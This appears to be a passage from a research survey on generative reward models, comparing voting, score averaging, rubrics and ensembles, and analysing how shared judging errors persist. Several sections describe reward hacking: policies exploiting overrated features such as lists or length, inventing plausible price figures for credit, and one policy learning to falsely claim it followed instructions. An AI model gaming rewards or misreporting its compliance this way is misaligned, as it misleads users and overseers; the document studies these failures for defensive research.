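Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, used PPO to train a reasoning model for a narrower task, deciding whether a solution to a competition mathematics problem is correct. They collected 64 solutions to each problem in the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition, and sampled 64 verdicts on each solution. Majority voting raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 94.5 to 97.5 per cent. On the 2025 problems, accuracy levelled off at about 96.0 per cent. The 2025 result is the better test because Shi and Jin had used the 2024 problems to choose which version of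 the model to keep. They attribute the remaining errors to a bias in the model that more samples cannot remove.

Voting may help less where no program can check the answer. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 judges to compare pieces of creative writing, using labels from a larger model. Majority votes over 5 and 16 reasoned judgments brought only "modest further gains" in static accuracy. Given the compute required, they used one judgment for each order of the two answers when they trained policies.

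### Averaging scores and breaking ties

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained pointwise versions of J1 on the same preference pairs. These models score one answer at a time from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. Training rewarded them for giving the better answer the higher score. Averaging 32 sampled scores raised accuracy on PPE from 55.8 to 60.4 per cent for the smaller model and from 57.9 to 70.0 per cent for the larger one. These gains are much bigger than those from the pairwise votes, although the base models and training data are the same.

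Much of the difference comes from ties, which count as errors here. On PPE's checkable tasks, the larger model, judging once at temperature zero, was 65.0 per cent accurate and gave both answers the same score in 13.7 per cent of pairs. Breaking those ties at random would have raised its accuracy to about 71.9 per cent. The mean of 32 scores reached 74.8 per cent, so random tie-breaking could have supplied about seven of the ten points gained. By the same calculation, ties account for about 4.7 of the smaller model's 6.9 points.

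With 32 samples, the larger pointwise model nearly matched its pairwise counterpart (70.0 against 70.4 per cent). Pointwise scoring needed sampling to become competitive. Sampling may also help DeepSeek-GRM partly by breaking ties between its scores, which are whole numbers by default.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, obtained an average score without repeated sampling. Before a language model writes a score, it computes a probability for every possible score. Most judges use the most likely score, or mode. Wang, Zhang and Choi instead weighted each score by its probability and took the mean. For example, if a judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, the modes tie at 7, but the means are 7.4 and 6.2.

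The researchers tested four existing language models as judges, without training them, and found the mean more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored single answers from 1 to 9 without written reasoning, switching from the mode to the mean raised accuracy on Reward Bench from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

Ties again explain most of the gain, even though this test gives half credit for a tie. The modes tied in 17 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o and 35 per cent for Llama. On those pairs, the mean picked the better answer 72 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 69 per cent for Llama, which accounts for about 3.7 points of GPT-4o's 4.0-point gain and 6.7 of Llama's 7.1. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the result also suggests that small differences between scores are informative.

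Written reasoning reduced the mean's advantage over the mode. When Llama had to explain its judgment briefly before scoring, the mean reached 72.7 per cent and the mode 69.6. Once a judge has written an explanation, it usually concentrates its probability on one score. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it. For a reward model that writes critiques, much of the useful variation may therefore lie between critiques, and capturing it requires sampling whole judgments. Wang and colleagues did not combine multiple reasoned judgments, but the pointwise J1 results show that averaging them can work.

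### Choosing among many answers

RRM accepts only two answers at a time, so it needs a tournament to choose among more. A full round robin among $n$ answers takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A knockout pairs answers at random and drops each one that loses, so it takes only $n - 1$ comparisons.

In one experiment, RRM chose among eight solutions to each problem in the MATH dataset. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct and the number of judgments, which is calculated by assuming that the round robin compared every pair.

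| Tournament | Votes per comparison | Judgments per problem | RRM-7B (%) | RRM-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 1 | 7 | 88.2 | 90.0 |
| Round robin | 1 | 28 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Knockout | 8 | 56 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| Round robin | 8 | 224 | 88.8 | 90.5 |

The method with the most judgments uses 32 times as many as the method with the fewest and gains at most 0.6 points. Voting helped more on a harder test, in which RRM chose among 32 answers to each PPE question through a knockout tournament. Taking five votes per comparison raised average accuracy from 66.8 to 68.2 per cent for the smaller model and from 77.4 to 79.7 per cent for the larger one. But on GPQA's science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 49.2 to 49.0 per cent.

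Reinforcement learning needs a rating for every answer, but a knockout tournament only finds a winner. A full round robin provides these ratings, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) instead compares each new answer with three of those already generated. An answer that beats three weak opponents would then have the same win rate as one that beats three strong ones, so the paper fits the Bradley–Terry model to the results to account for each opponent's strength.

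For problems with a definite final answer, Shi and Jin propose another rule, "pessimistic verification". It groups solutions by their final answer, averages Heimdall's verdicts within each group and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

$$r(a) - 0.1 \times \frac{\ln(NM)}{N_a M + 1}.$$

Here $r(a)$ is the share of verdicts that accept answer $a$, $N$ is the number of solutions, $M$ the number of verdicts on each, and $N_a$ the number of solutions that reach $a$. Suppose there are 64 solutions with one verdict each. An answer that appears once and is accepted scores 0.79. An answer that appears eight times and is accepted seven times scores 0.83, so it ranks higher despite its lower acceptance rate.

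On AIME 2025, this rule chose the correct answer for 83.3 per cent of problems, using 256 solutions per problem and 64 verdicts per solution. Taking the most common answer, without Heimdall, levelled off at 70 per cent. The grouping does not work for open-ended tasks, where two good answers rarely share a conclusion.

### Whether new principles drive the gain

RRM and Heimdall gain accuracy from new reasoning alone, unlike DeepSeek-GRM. J1 falls between these two approaches because its prompt tells the model to include its own evaluation criteria in its reasoning. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pairwise version with a prompt that requires an evaluation plan before the judgment. With one judgment per pair, this version did better than the standard one on three benchmark scores and worse on three.

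*Auto-Rubric* (2025) more directly compares voting with and without written rubrics, or lists of criteria. On Reward Bench 2, judges with rubrics were 6 to 7 points more accurate overall than judges without them, across different numbers of votes. Adding votes improved both, with most of the gain coming by the fifth vote. The benefit of rubrics was therefore largely separate from that of voting.

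In the ablation by Liu and colleagues, too, principles helped about as much with one judgment as with eight. Principles seem to improve each judgment but have little effect on how much sampling adds. A stricter test would compare the gain from resampling only the critiques, using one fixed set of principles, with the gain from resampling both.

In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) separate the criteria from the judge by giving the model a rubric from a person or another language model. The model can score one answer, compare two, or give a true-or-false verdict. They fine-tuned existing models on at most 14,000 examples, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's score from 88.7 to 89.6 per cent on Reward Bench and from 81.5 to 84.0 on RM-Bench. The 4-billion-parameter model improved more, from 81.8 to 87.5 and from 74.0 to 80.6. These results do not rely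 on voting.

Removing the rubrics from the training data of a cheaper fine-tuned version of the larger R3 model lowered its accuracy on RM-Bench from 83.5 to 76.3 per cent and on Reward Bench from 90.2 to 87.9. Removing the reasoning lowered the two scores more, to 71.2 and 82.6. Criteria can thus matter a good deal even when the model judges only once. Resampling R3 under one rubric would vary only its reasoning, but a developer could vary the criteria by supplying several rubrics.

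Other projects control that variation more closely. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) prompts a language model to write a rubric from each of several roles, then pools the rubrics into one score. *OpenRubrics* (2025) uses a separate model to write the rubric from the user's request alone. The rubric therefore cannot favour an answer the model has already read, and developers can store it for reuse. *C2* (2026) samples a rubric and has the judge label it helpful or misleading. If the judge labels it misleading, the judge starts again without it.

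Individual principles can be poor guides to which answer is better. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a judge scored answers from 0 to 100 on individual principles. Depending on how the rubric generator was trained, 19 or 28 per cent of the scores for rejected answers were 80 or higher. Combining several principles can reduce the effect of such misleading scores, provided that most of the other principles favour the better answer.

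### Gains by number of samples

The table below compares single judgments with the largest number of samples reported for each benchmark. The benchmarks, base models and treatment of ties differ, so the size of a gain does not show which method is better. The methods in the last two rows use the probabilities of the possible scores instead of repeated samples.

| Judge | Base model | Rule | Samples | Benchmark | Single (%) | Combined (%) | Gain |
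|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | Distilled Qwen | Majority | 16 | Reward Bench | 82.2 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| RRM-32B | Distilled Qwen | Majority | 16 | Reward Bench | 91.2 | 91.9 | 0.7 |
| J1-8B, pairwise | Llama-3.1 | Majority | 32 | PPE | 59.8 | 61.3 | 1.5 |
| J1-70B, pairwise | Llama-3.3 | Majority | 32 | PPE | 69.6 | 70.4 | 0.8 |
| J1-8B, pointwise | Llama-3.1 | Mean | 32 | PPE | 55.8 | 60.4 | 4.6 |
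| J1-70B, pointwise | Llama-3.3 | Mean | 32 | PPE | 57.9 | 70.0 | 12.1 |
| Heimdall | A reasoning model | Majority | 64 | AIME 2024 | 94.5 | 97.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained as a judge | Mean | None | Reward Bench | 72.2 | 79.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o | Untrained as a judge | Mean | None | Reward Bench | 84.0 | 88.0 | 4.0 |

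## What averaging removes from a reward and what it leaves

Averaging scores tends to cancel errors that vary between judgments, but errors that most judgments share remain, however many judgments are averaged. On a fixed test set, these shared errors only limit the gain in accuracy. They matter more in training, because the policy can learn to write the answers that the reward model consistently overrates.

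### Random and shared error

Suppose a reward model judges the same answers several times. The score of answer $i$ in judgment $j$ is

$$S_{ij} = q_i + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $q_i$ is the answer's true quality on the same scale, $b_i$ is the shared error, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise with an average of zero. If an answer deserves a 6 but the model's scores for it average 7, the shared error is +1. A single judgment that gives it a 9 has a further +2 of noise.

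Averaging $k$ judgments leaves $q_i$ and $b_i$ unchanged but reduces the noise. If the noise is independent between judgments and has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of $k$ noise terms has variance $k\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $k$ divides its variance by $k^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/k$. Averaging 32 judgments therefore cuts the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of about 5.7.

If the errors of any two judgments have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the sum also contains $k(k-1)$ covariance terms of $\rho\sigma^2$ each, so that

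$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\varepsilon_i) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{k}.$$

More judgments shrink only the second term. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging 32 judgments reduces the variance as much as averaging about 4.4 independent ones, and no number of judgments can reduce it more than five independent ones would.

Repeated samples from one model on one input use separate random draws, so their noise is independent. Their errors are correlated when the total error includes the shared error $b_i$. If $b_i$ has variance $\tau^2$ across answers, the total errors of two judgments of the same answer have correlation $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. The floor in the formula is then $\tau^2$, so "correlated errors" and "shared error" describe the same limit.

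The sampling procedure partly determines which errors the samples share. If the answers always appear in the same order, a judge that favours the first one will make the same mistake every time. Liu and colleagues shuffle the answers before each sample, which turns this bias into noise that averaging can remove.

The effect of an error also depends on how the judgments are combined. A large error in a minority of judgments can decide the outcome when scores are summed, but not under a majority vote. Neither method can correct an error present in most of the judgments.

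### How accuracy can rise while some errors become more certain

In the following invented example, each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. In 80 per cent of pairs, the better answer leads by 0.5 points on average. In the other 20 per cent, a shared error makes it trail by 0.5. The difference between two mean scores has a standard deviation of $1.5\sqrt{2/k}$, so the reward model picks the better answer in the first group with probability

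$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{1.5\sqrt{2/k}}\right) \approx \Phi\big(0.236\sqrt{k}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the second group the probability is one minus this value.

| Judgments | First group (%) | Second group (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 41 | 56 |
| 4 | 68 | 32 | 61 |
| 8 | 75 | 25 | 65 |
| 16 | 83 | 17 | 70 |
| 32 | 91 | 9 | 75 |
| No limit | 100 | 0 | 80 |

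Accuracy on a benchmark would rise by 19 points from 1 to 32 judgments, but in the second group it falls from 41 to 9 per cent. A single judgment is noisy enough that the better answer often wins by luck despite the shared error, but with 32 the reward model scores the worse answer higher about nine times in ten.

The table assumes that the second group stays at 20 per cent of the pairs, but training raises that share. In the first group the reward favours the better kind of answer, so the policy learns to write that kind, and eventually its answers no longer differ in that respect. A larger share of the remaining pairs then comes from the second group, where the reward pushes the policy towards the worse kind. If half of the first group's pairs disappear, the second group's share rises from 20 to 33 per cent. Once its share passes one half, extra judgments lower overall accuracy. At 60 per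 cent, a single judgment would be right in 48 per cent of pairs and the mean of 32 in only 42 per cent.

The policy can also find overrated answers that were too rare to appear in any test set. If one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the reward model, a group of 16 answers contains such an answer less than 2 per cent of the time. When one appears and scores highly, the update makes it more likely to appear in later groups.

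### The case for averaging

Noise is harmful when a developer selects the highest-scoring of many answers, because noise probably raised the winner's score. Averaging reduces this effect, and the benefit can be large. Suppose that across a policy's answers, the standard deviations are 1 for true quality, 0.5 for shared error and 1.5 for noise, and that all three are independent and normally distributed. The table shows how much each adds to the winner's score in a best-of-16 selection, in points above the average answer.

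| Judgments per answer | True quality | Shared error | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 2.12 |
| 8 | 1.43 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 1.54 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

With one judgment per response, most of the winner's high score is luck. Averaging 32 judgments removes almost all of the luck and raises the winner's true quality by 63 per cent. It also raises the error that the judgments share by 63 per cent, because a more precise score selects more strongly for everything it consistently measures. Averaging is still clearly worthwhile under these assumptions, since quality rises four times as much as error in absolute terms.

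That ratio stays fixed because the distributions are assumed to be normal. Rare but large shared errors behave differently. Suppose 1,000 answers have the same spread of quality and noise, and the only shared error is that the reward model overrates one answer by five points. With one judgment per answer, the overrated answer gets the highest score about a third of the time, because noise often lifts an ordinary answer above it. With 32 judgments, it gets the highest score about 93 per cent of the time. Averaging makes the reward more accurate for ordinary answers, but it also makes the exploit succeed more reliably.

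In reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n selection, each update draws on many answers to many prompts, so some of the noise cancels even with one judgment per answer. The expected score of an answer is $q_i + b_i$ with either 1 judgment or 32. Averaging therefore hardly changes the training objective, but it makes progress towards it faster and steadier. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which noise inflates. With the figures above, a one-point difference in quality adds 0.53 to an answer's advantage with one judgment and 0.87 with 32.

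Averaging also breaks ties by making scores finer, and much of the pointwise J1 models' gain comes from breaking ties. A single judgment from 1 to 10 has ten possible scores, while the sum of 32 judgments has 289 possible values. The policy can then learn from groups that would otherwise tie, though the small differences may come from error shared across judgments.

The strongest argument for DeepSeek-GRM's approach is Liu and colleagues' suggestion that, if each principle represents one perspective, more principles may reflect the true distribution of judgments more accurately. In the error equation, a model that always judges by one flawed principle makes a shared error. If it draws a new principle each time, and the principles are flawed in different ways, much of that error becomes noise and averages out. Shuffling the answers likewise turns much of the position bias into noise.

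Averaging works only if the principles vary between judgments. In the programming example with two candidate solutions, the second and third judgments use the same four principles with the same weights: 40 per cent for correctness, 30 for code structure, 20 for edge cases and 10 for efficiency. The first judgment also gives correctness 40 per cent, but splits the rest differently. One short programming task is a narrow sample, and open-ended queries may produce more variety. Even then, the average keeps any bias that the model's usual principles share.

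### What reward-model ensembles showed

Before generative reward models became common, researchers tried to reduce overoptimization by averaging the scores of several separately trained scalar models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used Gao and colleagues' setup, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. They trained the members of each ensemble on the same data with different random seeds. Besides the mean, they tested two conservative rules. One uses the lowest score in the ensemble, and the other subtracts a penalty that grows with the members' disagreement.

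The conservative rules nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n selection and improved performance by up to 70 per cent. In PPO they always reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. These results held even when the researchers corrupted a quarter of the preference labels.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were more cautious about averaging in *Helping or Herding?* They found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can disagree widely about the answers of an optimized policy. Averaging the models' scores helped, especially when the models had been pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But the policies still exploited errors that all the models shared. For example, when the researchers trained for helpfulness, the policy learned to write its answers as lists, which every model overrated.

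Later work on combining models has the same limit. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than a single member. In summarization, a policy trained on the averaged model won 79.4 per cent of comparisons with a policy trained on an individual member. But the researchers warn that if every member relies on length, the averaged model probably will too.

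An ensemble can remove more than repeated sampling can. For member $m$, the shared error splits into a part $c_i$ that all members have in common and a part $d_{im}$ that depends on that member's training. The mean of $M$ members with $k$ judgments each has the error

$$c_i + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} d_{im} + \frac{1}{Mk}\sum_{m,j} \varepsilon_{imj}.$$

Averaging 32 samples from one model reduces only the sampling noise in its reward. Averaging several separately trained models also reduces the errors specific to each model, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies could still exploit the errors the models share. Resampling one generative model should therefore offer less protection against exploitation than an ensemble, unless its sampled principles vary more than separately trained scalar models do.

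The conservative rules also lose much of their value when all the scores come from one model. They work because ensemble members score unfamiliar answers differently, which makes disagreement a sign of possible error. When one model consistently overrates an answer, its repeated scores are close together, so a penalty for disagreement would barely lower the answer's final score.

### Shared error in DeepSeek-GRM

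The accuracy of DeepSeek-GRM at different sample sizes shows roughly how much of its error is random. In the table below, the results for a single sample and the sum of 32 samples use a temperature of 0.5, and the last column compares them.

| Benchmark | Temperature zero (%) | One sample (%) | Sum of 32 (%) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench | 86.0 | 85.2 | 88.5 | 22 |
| RMB | 69.0 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 15 |
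| PPE, human preferences | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.3 | 8 |
| PPE, checkable tasks | 59.8 | 59.5 | 60.4 | 2 |
| Overall | 69.9 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 10 |

Summing 32 judgments raises overall accuracy by 3.1 points over a single sampled judgment, but by only 1.1 points over one judgment at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most likely token. The difference of about two points is the accuracy the model loses by sampling. Accuracy was already 70.6 per cent with eight samples, so most of the remaining errors would probably remain with many more. Some of them must be faults in the labels, especially where the labels record crowd preferences.

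Faulty labels are a less likely explanation on the checkable tasks, where sampling removed only about 2 per cent of the errors. On the coding pairs from MBPP-Plus, DeepSeek-GRM did no better than guessing, scoring 50.1 per cent at temperature zero and 49.9 per cent with 32 samples. The scalar baseline, built on the same base model, reached 68.8 per cent. The base model can evidently learn to tell these programs apart, but DeepSeek-GRM's written judgments do not, even with more samples.

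Many of the failures that Liu and colleagues examined by hand happened because the model lacked an ability, such as counting or pattern matching. Some of these failures may be random, since a model that counts badly can make a different mistake each time, but others recur.

In an example from *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, a user wants a college recommendation that contains the letter p at least 15 times. One answer has 16 and the other 13. Rubric-ARM, a reward model that judges by reading alone, compared the two answers three times in each order and chose the one with 13 all six times. It had stated the right rule, so a different principle would not have helped. A judge that counted the letters with a short program chose correctly in all six of its runs.

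Some of the failures also happened because the model gave its principles the wrong weights. Averaging helps if the weights vary around sensible values, but it doesn't correct a model that usually gives too much weight to clarity and too little to correctness.

The cryptocurrency example shows both problems. Price accuracy, which the model could not check, carried 30 per cent of the weight, and updating the table carried another 15. The answer with the price table received credit for both criteria in the critique. More samples could change the weight given to accuracy, but no sample would have access to market data. A policy could therefore earn credit for accuracy by inventing plausible figures. The candid answer still won. It did better in the critique on guidance and clarity, but these together carried only 35 per cent of the weight, so the final scores do not follow simply from the stated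 weights.

Part of the standard stays the same in every sample. DeepSeek-GRM's default prompt lists four general criteria whatever the query, and the model adds its own principles to them:

- instruction adherence
- usefulness
- level of detail
- relevance

For the level of detail criterion, an answer that covers all aspects of the issue earns 9 or 10 points and a very brief one earns 1 or 2. The prompt's example of an answer that lacks detail is a conclusion without an explanation, though for some questions that is what the user wants.

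These criteria can dominate the score. In two of the three judgments in the programming example, the model first discussed the programs under its own principles and then scored them on the four general criteria. Detail is often a real merit, and the prompt's wording does not prove that DeepSeek-GRM overrates long answers. But if the criterion that rewards detail does create a bias towards length, the bias will appear in every sample, and a policy can exploit it by writing more.

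### Whether a filter can remove shared error

The meta reward model rates the sampled judgments so that only the best-rated count, which in principle lets it correct a wrong verdict that averaging would leave in place. In the second group of the worked example, 41 per cent of single judgments are right, so a filter that recognized them could reverse the verdict. Filtering cannot help when every judgment makes the same mistake.

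Keeping only the better-rated half of 32 judgments raised accuracy on PPE's checkable tasks from 60.4 to 63.2 per cent. Accuracy rose to 64.7 per cent when Liu and colleagues kept eight judgments and to 65.2 when they kept one, so choosing a good judgment worked better on these tasks than averaging many. On RMB, averaging worked better, and accuracy fell from 70.3 per cent with 16 judgments to 65.2 with one.

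The improvement on checkable tasks was also uneven. With 16 of the 32 sampled judgments kept, about two thirds of the improvement came from the instruction-following pairs, where accuracy rose from 61.0 to 70.4 per cent. Accuracy on the coding pairs rose only from 49.9 to 50.8 per cent. Either the samples rarely contained a sound judgment of the code, or the meta reward model could not distinguish sound judgments from unsound ones.

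The filter also has shared errors, and rerunning it would not average them out because it rates the same judgment the same way every time. It is a scalar model with the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM, trained on labels that mark a judgment as good when its verdict is right. A policy trained on the filtered score optimizes against both models and can exploit any mistake they share.

### When the answers shape the criteria

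DeepSeek-GRM's principles depend on the answers as well as the query, so a policy that changes its answers can also change the criteria the reward model uses to score them.

Suppose an answer would normally score 7, and the policy learns to add a decorative table. In 60 per cent of judgments, the reward model responds by generating a principle about visual structure, giving it 20 per cent of the weight and scoring the answer 10 on it. The score in those judgments rises to 7.6, and the average over all judgments rises to 7.36. With noise of 1.5 points, a single judgment would often obscure this 0.36-point gain. The mean of 32 judgments has noise of only 0.27 points, so the policy can learn from the gain much more easily.

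The cryptocurrency example may contain a mild case of this. The user had asked the assistant to analyse the market and then complained that the prices were wrong. One of DeepSeek-GRM's principles, with 20 per cent of the weight, rewards guidance on how to do the analysis. The user had not asked for this, but one of the two answers offered it. The principle may have come from that answer, although a single example cannot establish that.

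Comparing answers can also hide the faults they share. If every answer in a group ignores a length limit, the limit does not help tell them apart, and a model that looks for differences may leave it out. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* makes this objection to rubrics derived from contrasts between good and bad answers.

If the reward model reads the answers first, it can write a principle about something nobody would have predicted from the query, such as an invented source or an unusual but valid approach. A list written in advance may omit the point that separates two answers, but the answers cannot influence it.

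### Criteria written from the query alone

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* presents ReVeR, a reward model that takes the second option. A generator with 4 billion parameters reads only the user's request and writes two kinds of criteria: hard rules, which an answer either meets or breaks, and principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. A separate judge of the same size then scores each answer on its own and can run short Python programs to check matters such as length. The final score is

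$$S = h + \frac{\bar p}{101},$$

where $h$ is the number of hard rules that the answer meets and $\bar p$ is its average score on the principles. The second term always stays below 1, so an answer that meets more hard rules wins regardless of its scores on the principles.

To make the training examples, a larger model wrote each rubric without seeing any answers, then judged the preferred and rejected answers separately. An example entered the training set only if the preferred answer scored higher, which left 30,310 of 41,388 preference pairs. So the labels affected which rubrics the generator learned from, but not what any one rubric contained.

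ReVeR averaged 68.1 per cent on a range of preference tests, compared with 66.3 for Rubric-ARM, which has 8 billion parameters. Judging each answer five times and averaging the scores raised ReVeR's result to 73.5. Accuracy on one set of reasoning pairs rose from 71.6 to 87.2 per cent, while on RubricBench's chat pairs it rose only from 52.7 to 55.1. Averaging apparently removed much of the error on the reasoning pairs but little on the chat pairs.

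RubricBench also contains rubrics that experts wrote from the request alone. The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well the generated criteria matched the expert ones. This score combines the share of expert criteria that a generated rubric covers with the share of generated criteria that match an expert criterion.

| Rubric generator | F1, chat | F1, instruction following | Preference accuracy (%) |
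|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM | 23.6 | 34.9 | 66.3 |
| ReVeR | 32.1 | 46.3 | 68.1 |
| ReVeR after reinforcement learning | 27.0 | 38.1 | 69.1 |

The last row shows ReVeR after further training that rewarded its generator whenever its rubric led the judge to the labelled answer. Accuracy rose by a point, but the rubrics became less like the experts'. The generator wrote fewer hard rules and more general principles, and it dropped some explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. It still never saw an answer when it wrote a rubric, so hiding the answers is not enough to keep the criteria faithful to the request, because training on preference pairs can also shift them.

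On the instruction-following test IFEval, using ReVeR to choose the best of 16 answers from a fixed 7-billion-parameter policy scored 9.8 points higher than taking a single answer and 3.7 points higher than using the best competing reward model. ReVeR achieved 67 per cent of the improvement possible with a perfect selector, compared with 41 per cent for the best competitor. Training the same policy with GRPO on ReVeR's rewards raised its average over several benchmarks from 53.9 to 56.6, or to 57.4 with the further-trained generator. Training on Rubric-ARM's rewards lowered the average to 51.8, as the policy learned to claim that it had followed its instructions.

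This comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding the answers. In use, Rubric-ARM's generator also receives only the request, although it learned from rubrics that contrasted good and bad answers. Much of the difference could come from ReVeR being able to run programs and scoring each answer separately.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, go a step further and fix the criteria before training begins. GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt, and another model turns explicit constraints into small programs. The same rubric and programs then apply to every answer that the policy writes to that prompt. The reward combines three scores between 0 and 1:

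$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}.$$

Here $s_r$ is the weighted share of the rubric that the answer satisfies, with half credit for partial success; $s_c$ is the share of programs it passes; and $s_g$ is a language model's overall rating without the rubric. For prompts with no checkable constraints, the formula omits $s_c$ and divides by $1 + \alpha$. In training, $\alpha$ falls gradually from 1 to 0, because the policy's answers become similar in overall quality and the overall rating distinguishes them less well.

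Weng and colleagues compared combinations of these scores, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge throughout. The table shows accuracy on Reward Bench 2 and the results of a 7-billion-parameter policy after training on each reward.

| Reward | Reward Bench 2 (%) | Policy on IFEval | Policy on WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Overall rating only | 80.0 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
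| Rubric only | 77.0 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 84.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall rating and programs | 85.1 | 69.2 | 59.3 |

On fixed comparisons with the stronger judge, the rubric alone was less accurate than the overall rating, which suggests that a list written in advance misses some of what matters. With the weaker judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rubric was more accurate, at 72.2 per cent against 66.3 per cent. Combining the two was more accurate than using either alone with both judges, as the error equation predicts when two measures make different mistakes. This supports the idea that varied criteria can turn shared error into error that averaging removes. The rubric-only reward also produced a model that wrote clearly better than the one trained on the overall rating, although the writing was graded by GPT-4.1, another language model.

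Weng and colleagues also measured noise directly by scoring the same answers ten times, using 100 prompts with checkable constraints and 16 answers to each. Without the programs, an answer's advantage changed sign between scorings in 18.6 per cent of cases, so training would have reinforced the answer after one scoring and discouraged it after another. Adding the programs reduced this to 11.8 per cent. The share of comparisons in which an answer that met fewer constraints ranked higher fell much further, from 14.8 to 3.1 per cent. This larger drop is partly a result of the setup, because the reward included the same programs that detected the errors. Still, a program that counts words makes no random errors, and persuasive writing does not bias its count.

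A fixed rubric carries a different risk, because a bad criterion or an important omission affects every answer to that prompt throughout training, and judging each answer 32 times would not correct it. When Weng and colleagues used an openly available model instead of GPT-5 to write the rubrics, accuracy fell from 77.0 to 75.0 per cent with the rubric alone, but only from 85.1 to 84.5 per cent with the full reward. A developer could reduce the risk further by generating several rubrics for each prompt, or by having people inspect them before training starts. People cannot inspect DeepSeek-GRM's principles before training, because the model generates them only after the policy has written its answers.

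## Whether accuracy on fixed comparisons predicts the trained policy

The third view of sampled judgments is that static accuracy is the wrong thing to improve, because some of a reward model's mistakes affect training far more than others. In tests by several groups, static accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n selection fairly well and those of reinforcement learning less reliably, but how well it predicted them depended heavily on the choice of test pairs.

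### Human votes on nine trained policies

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced PPE, one of the benchmarks in the DeepSeek paper, and checked whether it predicts how much people like a trained policy. They used nine reward models, all strong on Reward Bench, to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The original Llama model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer each reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and a randomly chosen lower-ranked one became the rejected answer. The researchers then put the trained policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

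Accuracy on PPE's human preference pairs predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues scored each reward model mainly on its weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit the reward model wherever it is weak. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes.

Some of DeepSeek-GRM's gain from sampling is less impressive because sampling helped much more on Reward Bench than on PPE's human preferences, which better predict the trained policy's performance.

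With only nine reward models, however, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.2 to 0.95 by the usual approximation. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures before naming the best. The negative result for Reward Bench comes from models near the top of its leaderboard, so it does not show that a low score on it would be an advantage.

Still, the more accurate reward model did not always produce the policy that voters rated higher. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter version on PPE's checkable tasks, at 63 against 60 per cent. Voters gave the policy trained with the larger model 1173 points and the one trained with the smaller model 1204, and the intervals around these ratings do not overlap. The policy scored 1178 before training.

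All the training answers came from the untrained model, so answers the policies learned to write during training could not expose new weaknesses in the reward models. Frick and colleagues warn that methods such as PPO, in which the policy keeps writing new answers, may need different qualities in a reward model.

### Accuracy and regret with a known gold reward

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran a more controlled experiment that included PPO. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model then served as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and gold. For each pair, they expressed the gold reward gained by optimizing the proxy as a fraction of the gain from optimizing the gold reward directly, and called the shortfall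 "policy regret".

The rank correlation between static accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Policies trained on equally accurate reward models could differ considerably, even though the reward models shared a base model and differed mainly in their label noise.

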